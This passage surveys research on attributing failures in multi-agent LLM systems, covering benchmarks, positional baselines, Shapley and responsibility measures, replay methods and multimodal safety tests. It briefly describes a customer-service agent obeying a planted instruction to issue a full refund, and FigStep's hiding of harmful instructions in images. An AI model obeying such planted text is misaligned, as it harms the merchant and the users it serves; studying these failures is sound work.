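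Incomplete traces are a separate problem, because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. If the trace omits the web agent's instructions, for example, an annotator may be unable to tell whether the agent was told to search for Thursday or misread "Friday". Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs.

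They tested the effect by removing information from their own traces. With the complete trace, GPT-4o named the right agent in 62% of runs and the right step in 28%. With only the agents' outputs, the figures fell to 51% and 16%, close to its results on Who&When. Some of the low scores in 2025 may therefore reflect missing evidence as well as poor reasoning.

Even with complete traces, early mistakes were hard to find. When the labelled step was in the first third of a Magentic-One run, step accuracy was 8%, compared with 52% for the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until a later step fails.

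### Accepting several answers

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) dropped the requirement to choose one step. Three experts independently annotated each of the 289 runs in its test, MP-Bench. They could mark any number of steps as causes of the failure, and they explained each choice and described what the agent should have done.

Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 56.1% were marked by only one, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three. These figures count steps, not runs, so they do not show how often the experts agreed on at least one cause. The researchers deliberately did not tell the experts what a correct run should look like, so some of the disagreement may come from different standards for what to mark. A shared rule like TraceElephant's would probably reduce it.

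MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts marked them and compares this with the model's own ranking, which combines several answers. The score is the normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG:

DCG = Σ g_k / log₂(k + 1)

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible ranking)

Here g_k is the value of the step the model ranked in position k. Suppose a step's value is the number of experts who marked it, and that in Ana's case all three experts mark step 2, two mark step 4 and one marks step 3. A model that ranks them 4, 2, 3 has a DCG of 2 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.39. The best ranking, 2, 4, 3, has a DCG of 4.76, so the model's nDCG is 0.92. On a test that accepted only step 2, the model's first choice, step 4, would score zero.

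Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-crafted systems and 0.79 on the automatically generated ones when steps with more agreement counted for more. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that earlier tests made models look bad at this task because they accepted only one answer.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Most of the models they tested are newer than GPT-4o. nDCG also gives partial credit, so an nDCG of 0.44 cannot be compared with a step accuracy of 8%. Scoring the same answers under both rules would show how much the single label matters.

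### Guessing by position

A model can also score well without understanding the run if the labelled step is often in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared models with three rules that never read the trace. The rules always name the first, middle or last step. The researchers then calculate the gain over the best rule:

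L = the method's step accuracy − the best positional rule's step accuracy

The last two rows below come from their own set of failures on τ-bench, the customer-service test. "Method tested" gives the best result among the methods they ran themselves. All figures are percentages.

| Failures | Best rule | Rule's accuracy | Method tested | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted | Last | 12 | 17 | 28 |
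| Who&When, algorithm-generated | First | 16 | 30 | 52 |
| τ-bench shop, Llama 8B | Last | 96 | 12 | – |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 70B | Last | 67 | 31 | – |

The 96% comes from a labelling convention. In most of the τ-bench failures, the agent gave up without doing anything that ruled out success. There was no wrong action to label, so the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end of the run. Replaying the runs confirmed that only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a step that made success impossible.

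A model that did not know this convention would look worse than it was. Mistral-Small-24B named the labelled step in 41% of one set of airline failures and 5% of another. When the researchers told it to name the point of giving up, its accuracy rose to 85% and 31%, which means much of its earlier error came from not knowing which step counted as decisive.

On Who&When's hand-crafted runs, always naming the last step is right 12% of the time. In 2025, GPT-4o's three basic methods all scored below that, and the combined method scored about the same, at 12.28%. Opus 4.8 scored 39.29%, about 27 points above the rule, but on only about half of the 58 runs used to score the rule. The small models' probes beat the best rule by a wide margin on the algorithm-generated runs. The evidence from the hand-crafted runs is much weaker, because the probes found only five to eight steps out of 28, compared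 with about three for the rule.

Some methods use position explicitly. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts each step's score for its place in the run. This may be useful, since faults may be more common at certain points, but only a comparison with a rule that uses position alone would show how much the method gains from reading the trace.

A method that names several steps should be compared with a baseline that makes the same number of guesses. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on successful runs and had it pick the three most unusual steps in each failed run in Who&When. The step labelled as at fault was among the three in 45.1% of runs. They compared this with a single random guess, which was right in 13.7% of runs. Three different random guesses would be right about three times as often, in about 41% of runs, so the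 detector's advantage on this measure is small.

### Errors that researchers put there

Researchers can avoid some of the doubt about labels by causing the failure themselves. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. The responsible agent and step are known for the resulting 12,326 failures because each run had succeeded without the error.

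Inserted errors seem much easier to diagnose than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple ranking method on the words and parts of words in each step. The method found 90.86% of the inserted errors in Who&When Pro's text runs but only 27.06% of the labelled steps in TraceElephant, whose failures arose naturally.

Who&When Pro and TraceElephant differ in more than the type of failure. The Who&When Pro runs have about six candidate steps each, compared with 27 in TraceElephant, and there were nearly 30 times as many of them to learn from. Inserted errors may also leave recognisable wording, and each has a single known cause, while a natural failure may have several. A high score on inserted errors is therefore good evidence that a method can find that kind of error, but little evidence of how well it will work on a developer's own failures.

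### Crashes that count as agents' mistakes

Sometimes a run fails because of the harness. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the text of all 184 Who&When traces for signs of such failures. In 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45%), the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator and stopped the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. None of the algorithm-generated runs had this fault.

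Who&When's annotators had to name an agent as the one at fault. In the 25 runs where the harness supplied the answer, they blamed the orchestrator four times and another agent, usually the web agent, 21 times. A model that correctly blamed the harness for these runs would be marked wrong. If Zheng and colleagues' test set has a typical share of such runs, the harness supplied the answer in about 12 of its 28 hand-crafted traces.

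The crash does not prove that the labels are wrong. If the web agent had already sent the team in the wrong direction, the run might have failed without the crash, and blaming the web agent would be reasonable. If the team was still on course, the blame belongs to the harness. Searching the text doesn't show which case applies. Wang and colleagues recommend marking such runs in attribution tests and reporting them separately from agent errors when evaluating agents. This would at least show whether a model's score depends on them.

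The researchers also had Claude read 88 Who&When runs in full and find where the fault first entered, without using the human labels. Its answer matched the labelled step in 40 runs, was earlier in 37 and was later in 11. The earlier answers usually pointed to a plan or list of facts that already contained the wrong assumption. In most of the 11 later cases, the labelled step was a real mistake that the agents had repaired, and a different fault caused the failure. If Claude's reading is correct, these labels seem to be wrong even under Who&When's own rule. The researchers looked at all 11 later cases by hand, but no human annotators checked a sample of Claude's records.

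### Whether to keep a single label

The main argument for a single label is that it gives a developer a place to start the repair. "The planner wrote the wrong day" is more useful than a list of every questionable step. Lists can also be long and imprecise. When Yeh and colleagues let GPT-5 name several steps, its answers included the labelled step in 27.5% of the Who&When runs, but on average only 11.1% of the steps it named matched the label.

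Single labels are also easy to add up across many runs. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent blamed most often in the hand-crafted runs, although they rarely found the right step. These totals could help a developer decide which agent to improve first. But if the web agent's total includes runs that ended in a crash, the developer might work on that agent when the content filter needed attention.

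The argument against a single label is that many failures can be repaired in more than one way. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that several steps can pass the counterfactual test and chooses the earliest only to follow the benchmark. Yeh and colleagues add that several errors can jointly cause a failure, so correcting one would not be enough. They also point out that annotators can't check just by reading what a correction would have done. They label every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure.

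Multiple errors in a single run are common. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81.1% of the 143 traces in TRAIL, another set of annotated agent runs, contain more than one marked error, with an average of four. In 34 of the 95 failed runs that Claude annotated for Wang and colleagues, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure.

The best fix may also be outside the labelled step. In 68 of those 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of the 68 no agent acted on it. A better check might have caught many of these errors, whichever agent made them. The researchers did not add such a check and rerun the agents, so its benefit is untested.

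A single label is therefore a reasonable place to start a repair, but evaluators shouldn't use it to mark every other answer wrong. They can keep the label's practical advantages by recording the rule used to choose it, listing other plausible steps in order, and allowing "harness" and "cannot tell" as answers. For Ana's train fare, the record could put the planner's wrong date first and the verifier's missed check second. The developer could then correct how the planner copies dates and make the verifier compare each answer with the original question, which would also catch other planning mistakes.

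## Dividing blame between causes that act together

Correcting either the planner's wrong date or the verifier's missed check would have given Ana the right train fare. The counterfactual test, also called the but-for test, is to check whether removing a given error would have prevented the failure. It works well when a failure has one cause, but it can mislead when two errors act together.

Ana's failure needed both errors. Each passes the test, so each gets full blame, and an evaluator who adds up the blame over many runs will count this failure twice.

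Suppose instead that the team has two web agents that search different sites, and both look up Thursday by mistake. Thursday's fare is £9 on both sites, Friday's is £14, and the team reports the cheaper result. Correcting only one agent doesn't change the answer, because the other still finds the £9 fare. Neither error passes the test, so neither agent gets blame, although both made the mistake that produced the wrong answer.

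### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a number. They count something as a cause if the outcome would depend on it once certain other facts were different. Its degree of responsibility is:

degree = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this cause. In an election won 6–5, each of the winner's supporters could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote mattered, so N is 5 and each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

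By this measure, the two web agents each have a degree of 1/2, because correcting one would make the outcome depend on the other. The planner and the verifier each have a degree of 1. The formula identifies the causes that the but-for test missed, but it still double counts. In the 6–5 election, the degrees add up to 6, because they measure how close each cause came to being decisive on its own, not its share of a total.

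The answer also depends on which events the evaluator records. In an example Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If the evaluator records only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the evaluator also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree is 0 and Suzy's is 1, or 1/2 if the evaluator refuses to consider a case in which Billy's accurate throw misses. An agent's trace can raise the same problem. If the team used whichever £9 result arrived first, recording the order in the trace would shift the blame to one web agent.

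### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, from game theory, does divide a total into shares. The evaluator imagines adding the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each fault its average effect at the moment it joins:

φ_i = Σ over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of faults, S is any set of faults that excludes i, and v(S) is the probability of failure when only the faults in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the faults in S come before i.

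In an invented example, a tool can return a wrong value and an agent can misread a table. The task fails with probability 0.05 when neither fault is present, 0.25 with only the wrong value, 0.15 with only the misreading and 0.85 with both. The two faults together therefore add 0.80 to the probability of failure. There are several ways to divide it:

| Method | Wrong value | Misreading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
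| Start with no faults and add one | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Start with both faults and repair one | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Shapley share | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Repairing the tool value lowers the failure probability from 0.85 to 0.15, and repairing the misreading lowers it to 0.25. These reductions of 0.70 and 0.60 add up to 1.30, which is more than the 0.80 to be explained. Two faults can be repaired in only two orders, so each Shapley share is the average of the first two rows. The tool value's share is (0.20 + 0.70) / 2, or 0.45.

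The interaction is the part that neither fault produces alone:

interaction = 0.85 − 0.25 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50

The Shapley calculation gives each fault half of this joint effect. That split is a convention, and no experiment could show that 0.25 of the effect belongs to the tool.

A share also does not show whether one repair is enough. The planner and verifier get 1/2 each, and so do the two web agents. But a developer can fix the first team by correcting either error, and has to correct both to fix the second. The interaction is +1 for the planner and verifier and −1 for the web agents, so an evaluator should report its sign alongside the shares.

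Degree of responsibility has its own limitation, since it can give the same score to players with different roles. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players in which players 1 and 3 form one responsible group and players 2 and 3 form another. All three have a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both groups. If either pair is enough to produce the outcome, the Shapley shares are 2/3 for player 3 and 1/6 for each of the others.

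For repairing a system, a list of steps to correct may be more useful than shares of blame. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step set as the smallest set of steps that, if corrected together, would produce the right outcome. For the web agents, that set contains both searches. For the planner and verifier, there are two such sets, each containing one step.

### Who had the duty to check

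To calculate any of these numbers, the evaluator has to decide what would have happened in place of the error. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes, but does not test, a method for dividing credit among agents after a successful run. The method removes an agent by replaying the run up to that agent's first turn, then substituting a baseline such as doing nothing. An agent that made the team worse gets a negative share of the credit.

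In Ana's failure, the verifier's share is zero if the baseline is doing nothing, because a verifier that approves everything has the same effect as no verifier. With a competent verifier as the baseline, the verifier's share is 1/2. The second baseline suits Ana's team because checking was the verifier's job, which we know from the team's design, not from the calculation.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the best available action as their baseline. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If both had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The chance of a crash would then have been 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12, which leaves 0.88 to divide between them. The first car's share is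 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first had a better chance of preventing the crash. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. Their example does not specify, for instance, whether either car had right of way.

What a party knew matters too. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that a party considered possible before acting:

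blame = Σ (probability of situation × degree of responsibility in it)

They describe a doctor who gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, and the patient dies from its side effects. If the doctor did not know about the side effects, this formula gives the doctor a blame of 0. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about them and checked the patient's blood pressure, and with that knowledge the blame would be high. Likewise, the shares of 0.45 and 0.35 do not make the tool's provider more responsible than the agent's developer. If the developer had promised to check every value against a second source, the developer might bear most of the responsibility.

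### Causal Agent Replay

The Shapley example assumes the failure probabilities are known. Someone has to estimate them for a real agent by rerunning it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The harmful action is the tool call, but the agent made the mistake one step earlier, when it decided to refund.

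To find that step, Shah's software restores the text the agent had before a given step, has the same model choose again, and lets the agent continue to the end. The software repeats this many times and measures, with a confidence interval, how far the rate of bad outcomes moves from the original run. It can also force a particular action, change a tool result, edit the history or swap the model.

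Choosing a step again also means rerunning every later step, which distorts the result. Suppose that only the second of three steps matters, and that the agent gets it wrong in 30% of attempts. Choosing the second step again lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%. Choosing the irrelevant first step again has the same effect, because the agent then repeats the second step too. Choosing the third step again changes nothing. Shah therefore blames the last step whose effect is clearly different from zero, called the point of commitment, which in this example is correctly the second step.

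When a failure requires two errors, the rule tends to assign blame to the later one. If Ana's verifier would sometimes catch the wrong date on a second attempt, the rule assigns blame to the verifier, although the planner's error came first. Redrawing also can't expose a mistake the agent makes every time. If the planner's instructions always lead it to write "Thursday", new attempts will fail too, and the planner's step will seem harmless. Forcing the planner to write the correct date would reveal the error.

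Shah adds a Shapley calculation for joint failures. The software keeps some steps as they were and redraws the others. The validation uses two synthetic models with known causes. In the first, the method found the decisive middle step. In the second, which had three steps, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Their sum was 0.909, compared with a true total of 0.91.

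That total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong in 30% of redraws, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The true shares are therefore 0.455 each, so the estimates are good. Redrawing one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to far more than the total.

These tests show that the calculations work when their assumptions hold, but they provide no evidence about real agents, which have longer runs and less orderly causes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) also points out that Shah reports no figure for how closely replays match the original run.

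### Decisions and infrastructure faults

A replay that changes only the agent's steps can attribute a failure only to the agent. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) studied a simulated payment system in which messages can arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. In one episode, a customer's payment for a $24.99 order went through, but the message confirming it never reached the payment processor. The agent kept checking, saw no confirmation and escalated the case, which left the merchant $28.00 worse off than an ideal decision would have.

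Sharma reran the episode with different messages repaired. Either restoring the lost message or correcting the order of messages in the bank feed was enough to remove the $28.00 loss, so each fault had a Shapley share of $14.00. A method limited to the agent's steps assigned the whole $28.00 to the agent for not shipping the order at the start, when it had no evidence of payment.

For any episode, Sharma divides the loss L into three parts:

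L(agent, faults) = [L(agent, faults) − L(agent, no faults)] + [L(agent, no faults) − L(best agent, no faults)] + L(best agent, no faults)

The parts measure the effect of the infrastructure, the effect of the agent's decisions, and the loss that remains with the best practical agent. They always add up to the total, but their sizes can depend on which cause is repaired first. In the earlier example, repairing the tool first assigns 0.70 to the tool and 0.10 to the agent's misreading, while correcting the misreading first assigns 0.20 to the tool and 0.60 to the misreading. Sharma repairs the infrastructure first, so any loss that needs both a lost message and a poor decision counts against the infrastructure.

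Sharma also planted known causes in 545 episodes, along with harmless faults as distractors. The table shows how often four of the methods named a true cause, in per cent:

| What the method changes | One fault | Two faults, both needed | Two faults, either enough | Agent at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One message at a time | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Smallest set of messages that removes the loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
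| Agent's steps and messages, with Shapley shares | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first method blamed the agent for $114,383.40 of losses that the infrastructure had caused. Its zeros were inevitable, as Sharma acknowledges, because it cannot single out a message. It is also a simplified stand-in for Shah's software, which can change tool results, so this was not a test of that software. The other rows show the value of testing faults together, because repairing messages one at a time never found the cause when either of two faults was enough to produce the failure.

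The perfect scores come from a simulation in which the methods can repair exactly the kind of fault that Sharma planted. The agents were fixed programs, not language models. In episodes without planted causes, repairing messages one at a time failed to account for the whole infrastructure effect 27.8% of the time. That rate was measured in the simulator and could be very different in real payment systems.

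Faults can sometimes reduce a loss. One program in the simulation shipped orders at the first sign of payment, and lost messages sometimes kept it from shipping too soon. The infrastructure effect for that program was −6.8% of its loss.

### Cost and randomness

Testing every combination of n faults takes 2^n set-ups, so ten faults would need 1,024, each with repeated runs if the agent behaves randomly. Sampling some of the orders takes fewer runs but is less precise. In Sharma's simulation, finding the smallest sufficient set took 2.3 reruns per episode on average, while the Shapley method took 280.1. A developer who only wants to know what to repair could use the search for the smallest sufficient set.

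Randomness creates false credit as well as noise. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, asked 13 models to repair 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop's back office by replacing one action. The original agent then continued from that point five times. For comparison, it also continued five times after repeating its own original action, as a placebo:

causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

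When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and changed nothing, the agent still succeeded in 27.7% of reruns. Without this placebo, a useless diagnosis could have received credit for these recoveries. The best model, Grok 4.7, had a success rate of 55.8% and a causal repair of 51.3 points, though its lead over the other models was not statistically significant.

The results also support accepting more than one answer. In one run, nine models changed an email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three of five. With the placebo, the agent succeeded once at step 43 and never at step 34, so both repairs seem to have helped. In five of the 62 runs, no model found a repair. Some of these runs may have needed two corrections, which a test of single actions can't detect.

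### Hidden differences between replays

A rerun supports a causal claim only if it starts from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored copies of each state and compared what happened next with the original run. The copies differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Copies of the same state always matched one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed that they differed from the original.

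The saved states did not include the position of the random number generator. Restoring it as well made every copy match the original. The final score was the same in all cases, so the differences did not change any verdict in this test. But the test used a fixed program instead of a language model, and an extra tool failure might change what a model does next.

How well a run replays also depends on what the evaluator compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They compared the printed output, the database changes and the test result. All three matched in 42 runs under the declared settings, and in 68 when they reset the random number generator before each step. Ignoring the printed output raised these counts to 66 and 70, so most of the mismatches were only in the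 printed text, such as expiry times. These differences may not matter when replaying fixed code, but a live agent could read the text and act on it.

More reruns will not fix a faulty starting point. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) explains that averaging reduces random noise but generally cannot remove a systematic shift. Models that run on a provider's servers can also give different answers even at settings meant to make them repeatable, so an evaluator has to compare success rates over many runs instead of expecting an exact match.

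### Actions that nobody can take back

Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. If a real agent has sent a refund, running the step again could send a second one. Canale and Soulis include refunds, cancellations and emails, but only inside a simulated shop that they can restore. An evaluator of a live system could reuse recorded tool results up to the changed step, but has no recorded reply to an action that the agent never took. The evaluator has to simulate that reply, and a mistake in the simulation could look like an effect of the repair.

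A customer's response is just as hard to replay. Once a customer has complained or closed the account, nobody can observe how that person would have responded to a better message. The trace can support a hypothesis about the cause, but the evaluator should record the hypothesis as untested.

### When a picture and a request are harmful only together

Some failures come from inputs that are each harmless alone. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) gives the example of a photograph taken looking down from a rooftop, paired with a request to encourage "exploring new worlds". Together they suggest that the user may be thinking of suicide. The paper introduced a test, SIUO, with 167 such cases written by people. GPT-4V, the best model tested, answered safely about 53% of the time, though current models may do much better.

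The danger disappears if someone replaces the rooftop photograph with one of a park, or changes the request to "describe this view". Both inputs therefore pass the but-for test, and their interaction accounts for all of the harm. Blaming the photograph would lead a developer to block rooftop views, most of which are harmless. The fault is in how the model combined the two inputs. Filters that check only for openly harmful material are unlikely to help. One company's safety filter classed 94.76% of SIUO's entries as safe.

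Other tests distribute the harm differently. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a test for video generators, calls harm "full" if every input is harmful alone, "diluted" if only some are, and "composed" if none are. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar categories. It lists SIUO under safe text with a safe image, and FigStep, which puts harmful instructions inside a picture, under safe text with an unsafe image.

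An evaluator needs to check these categories by testing each part alone. *VLSBench* (2024) found that the text in some existing tests already reveals the danger in the picture, as when a question mentions the gun in a photograph. If the text alone would lead to the same harmful answer, the failure isn't evidence of a weakness in handling images. *MSTS* (2025) took prompts that were unsafe only when the picture and text were combined, and rewrote them as text alone. The two models tested misunderstood the picture-and-text versions more often than the text-only ones and gave more unsafe answers to them.

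Even when the danger is visible only in the picture, the model may have detected it. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) made 60 pairs of images that differ in one small region, such as a traffic light that is red in only one of them. They asked three open models whether a request like "Can I cross now?" was safe with each image, and also asked directly about the edited detail.

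The models judged an unsafe image safe in 78 cases, and in 61 of these they answered the direct question correctly. Some correct answers could be luck, since the question was yes or no, but in 54 of the 78 cases the models answered correctly for both images in the pair. A direct question also points the model to the detail, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model noticed it unprompted. Still, retraining the models to recognise red lights would probably not fix most of these failures. When the researchers strengthened the connection between the text after the image and the image regions that most suggested danger, the models caught 32 of 59 hazards they had previously missed.

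*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) looks for ordinary wrong answers that appear only when both the picture and the text change. It tests the model on the original input, with only the picture changed, with only the text changed, and with both changed. It attributes a failure to the combination only if the model is right in the first three cases and wrong in the fourth, and the correct answer is the same in all four. This check rejected 22.5% of the candidate failures, mostly because of problems with the combined input itself, such as a change in the correct answer.

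Passing the four-cell test doesn't prove that the two changes interact. Suppose a model's score for the right answer is 2.0 points above its score for the wrong one. A blurrier picture cuts this lead by 1.2 points, and a reworded question cuts it by 1.1. The model still answers correctly with either change alone, but with both, the lead is −0.3 and it answers wrongly. Judged only by right and wrong answers, the failure is due entirely to the combination, even though the effects on the score just add up. Duan and colleagues therefore calculate the interaction from the scores, with the same formula as in the Shapley example. Where scores were available, only 16.5% of the joint failures went beyond what adding the two effects would predict. For the rest, making the model less sensitive to either change could be enough to prevent the error.
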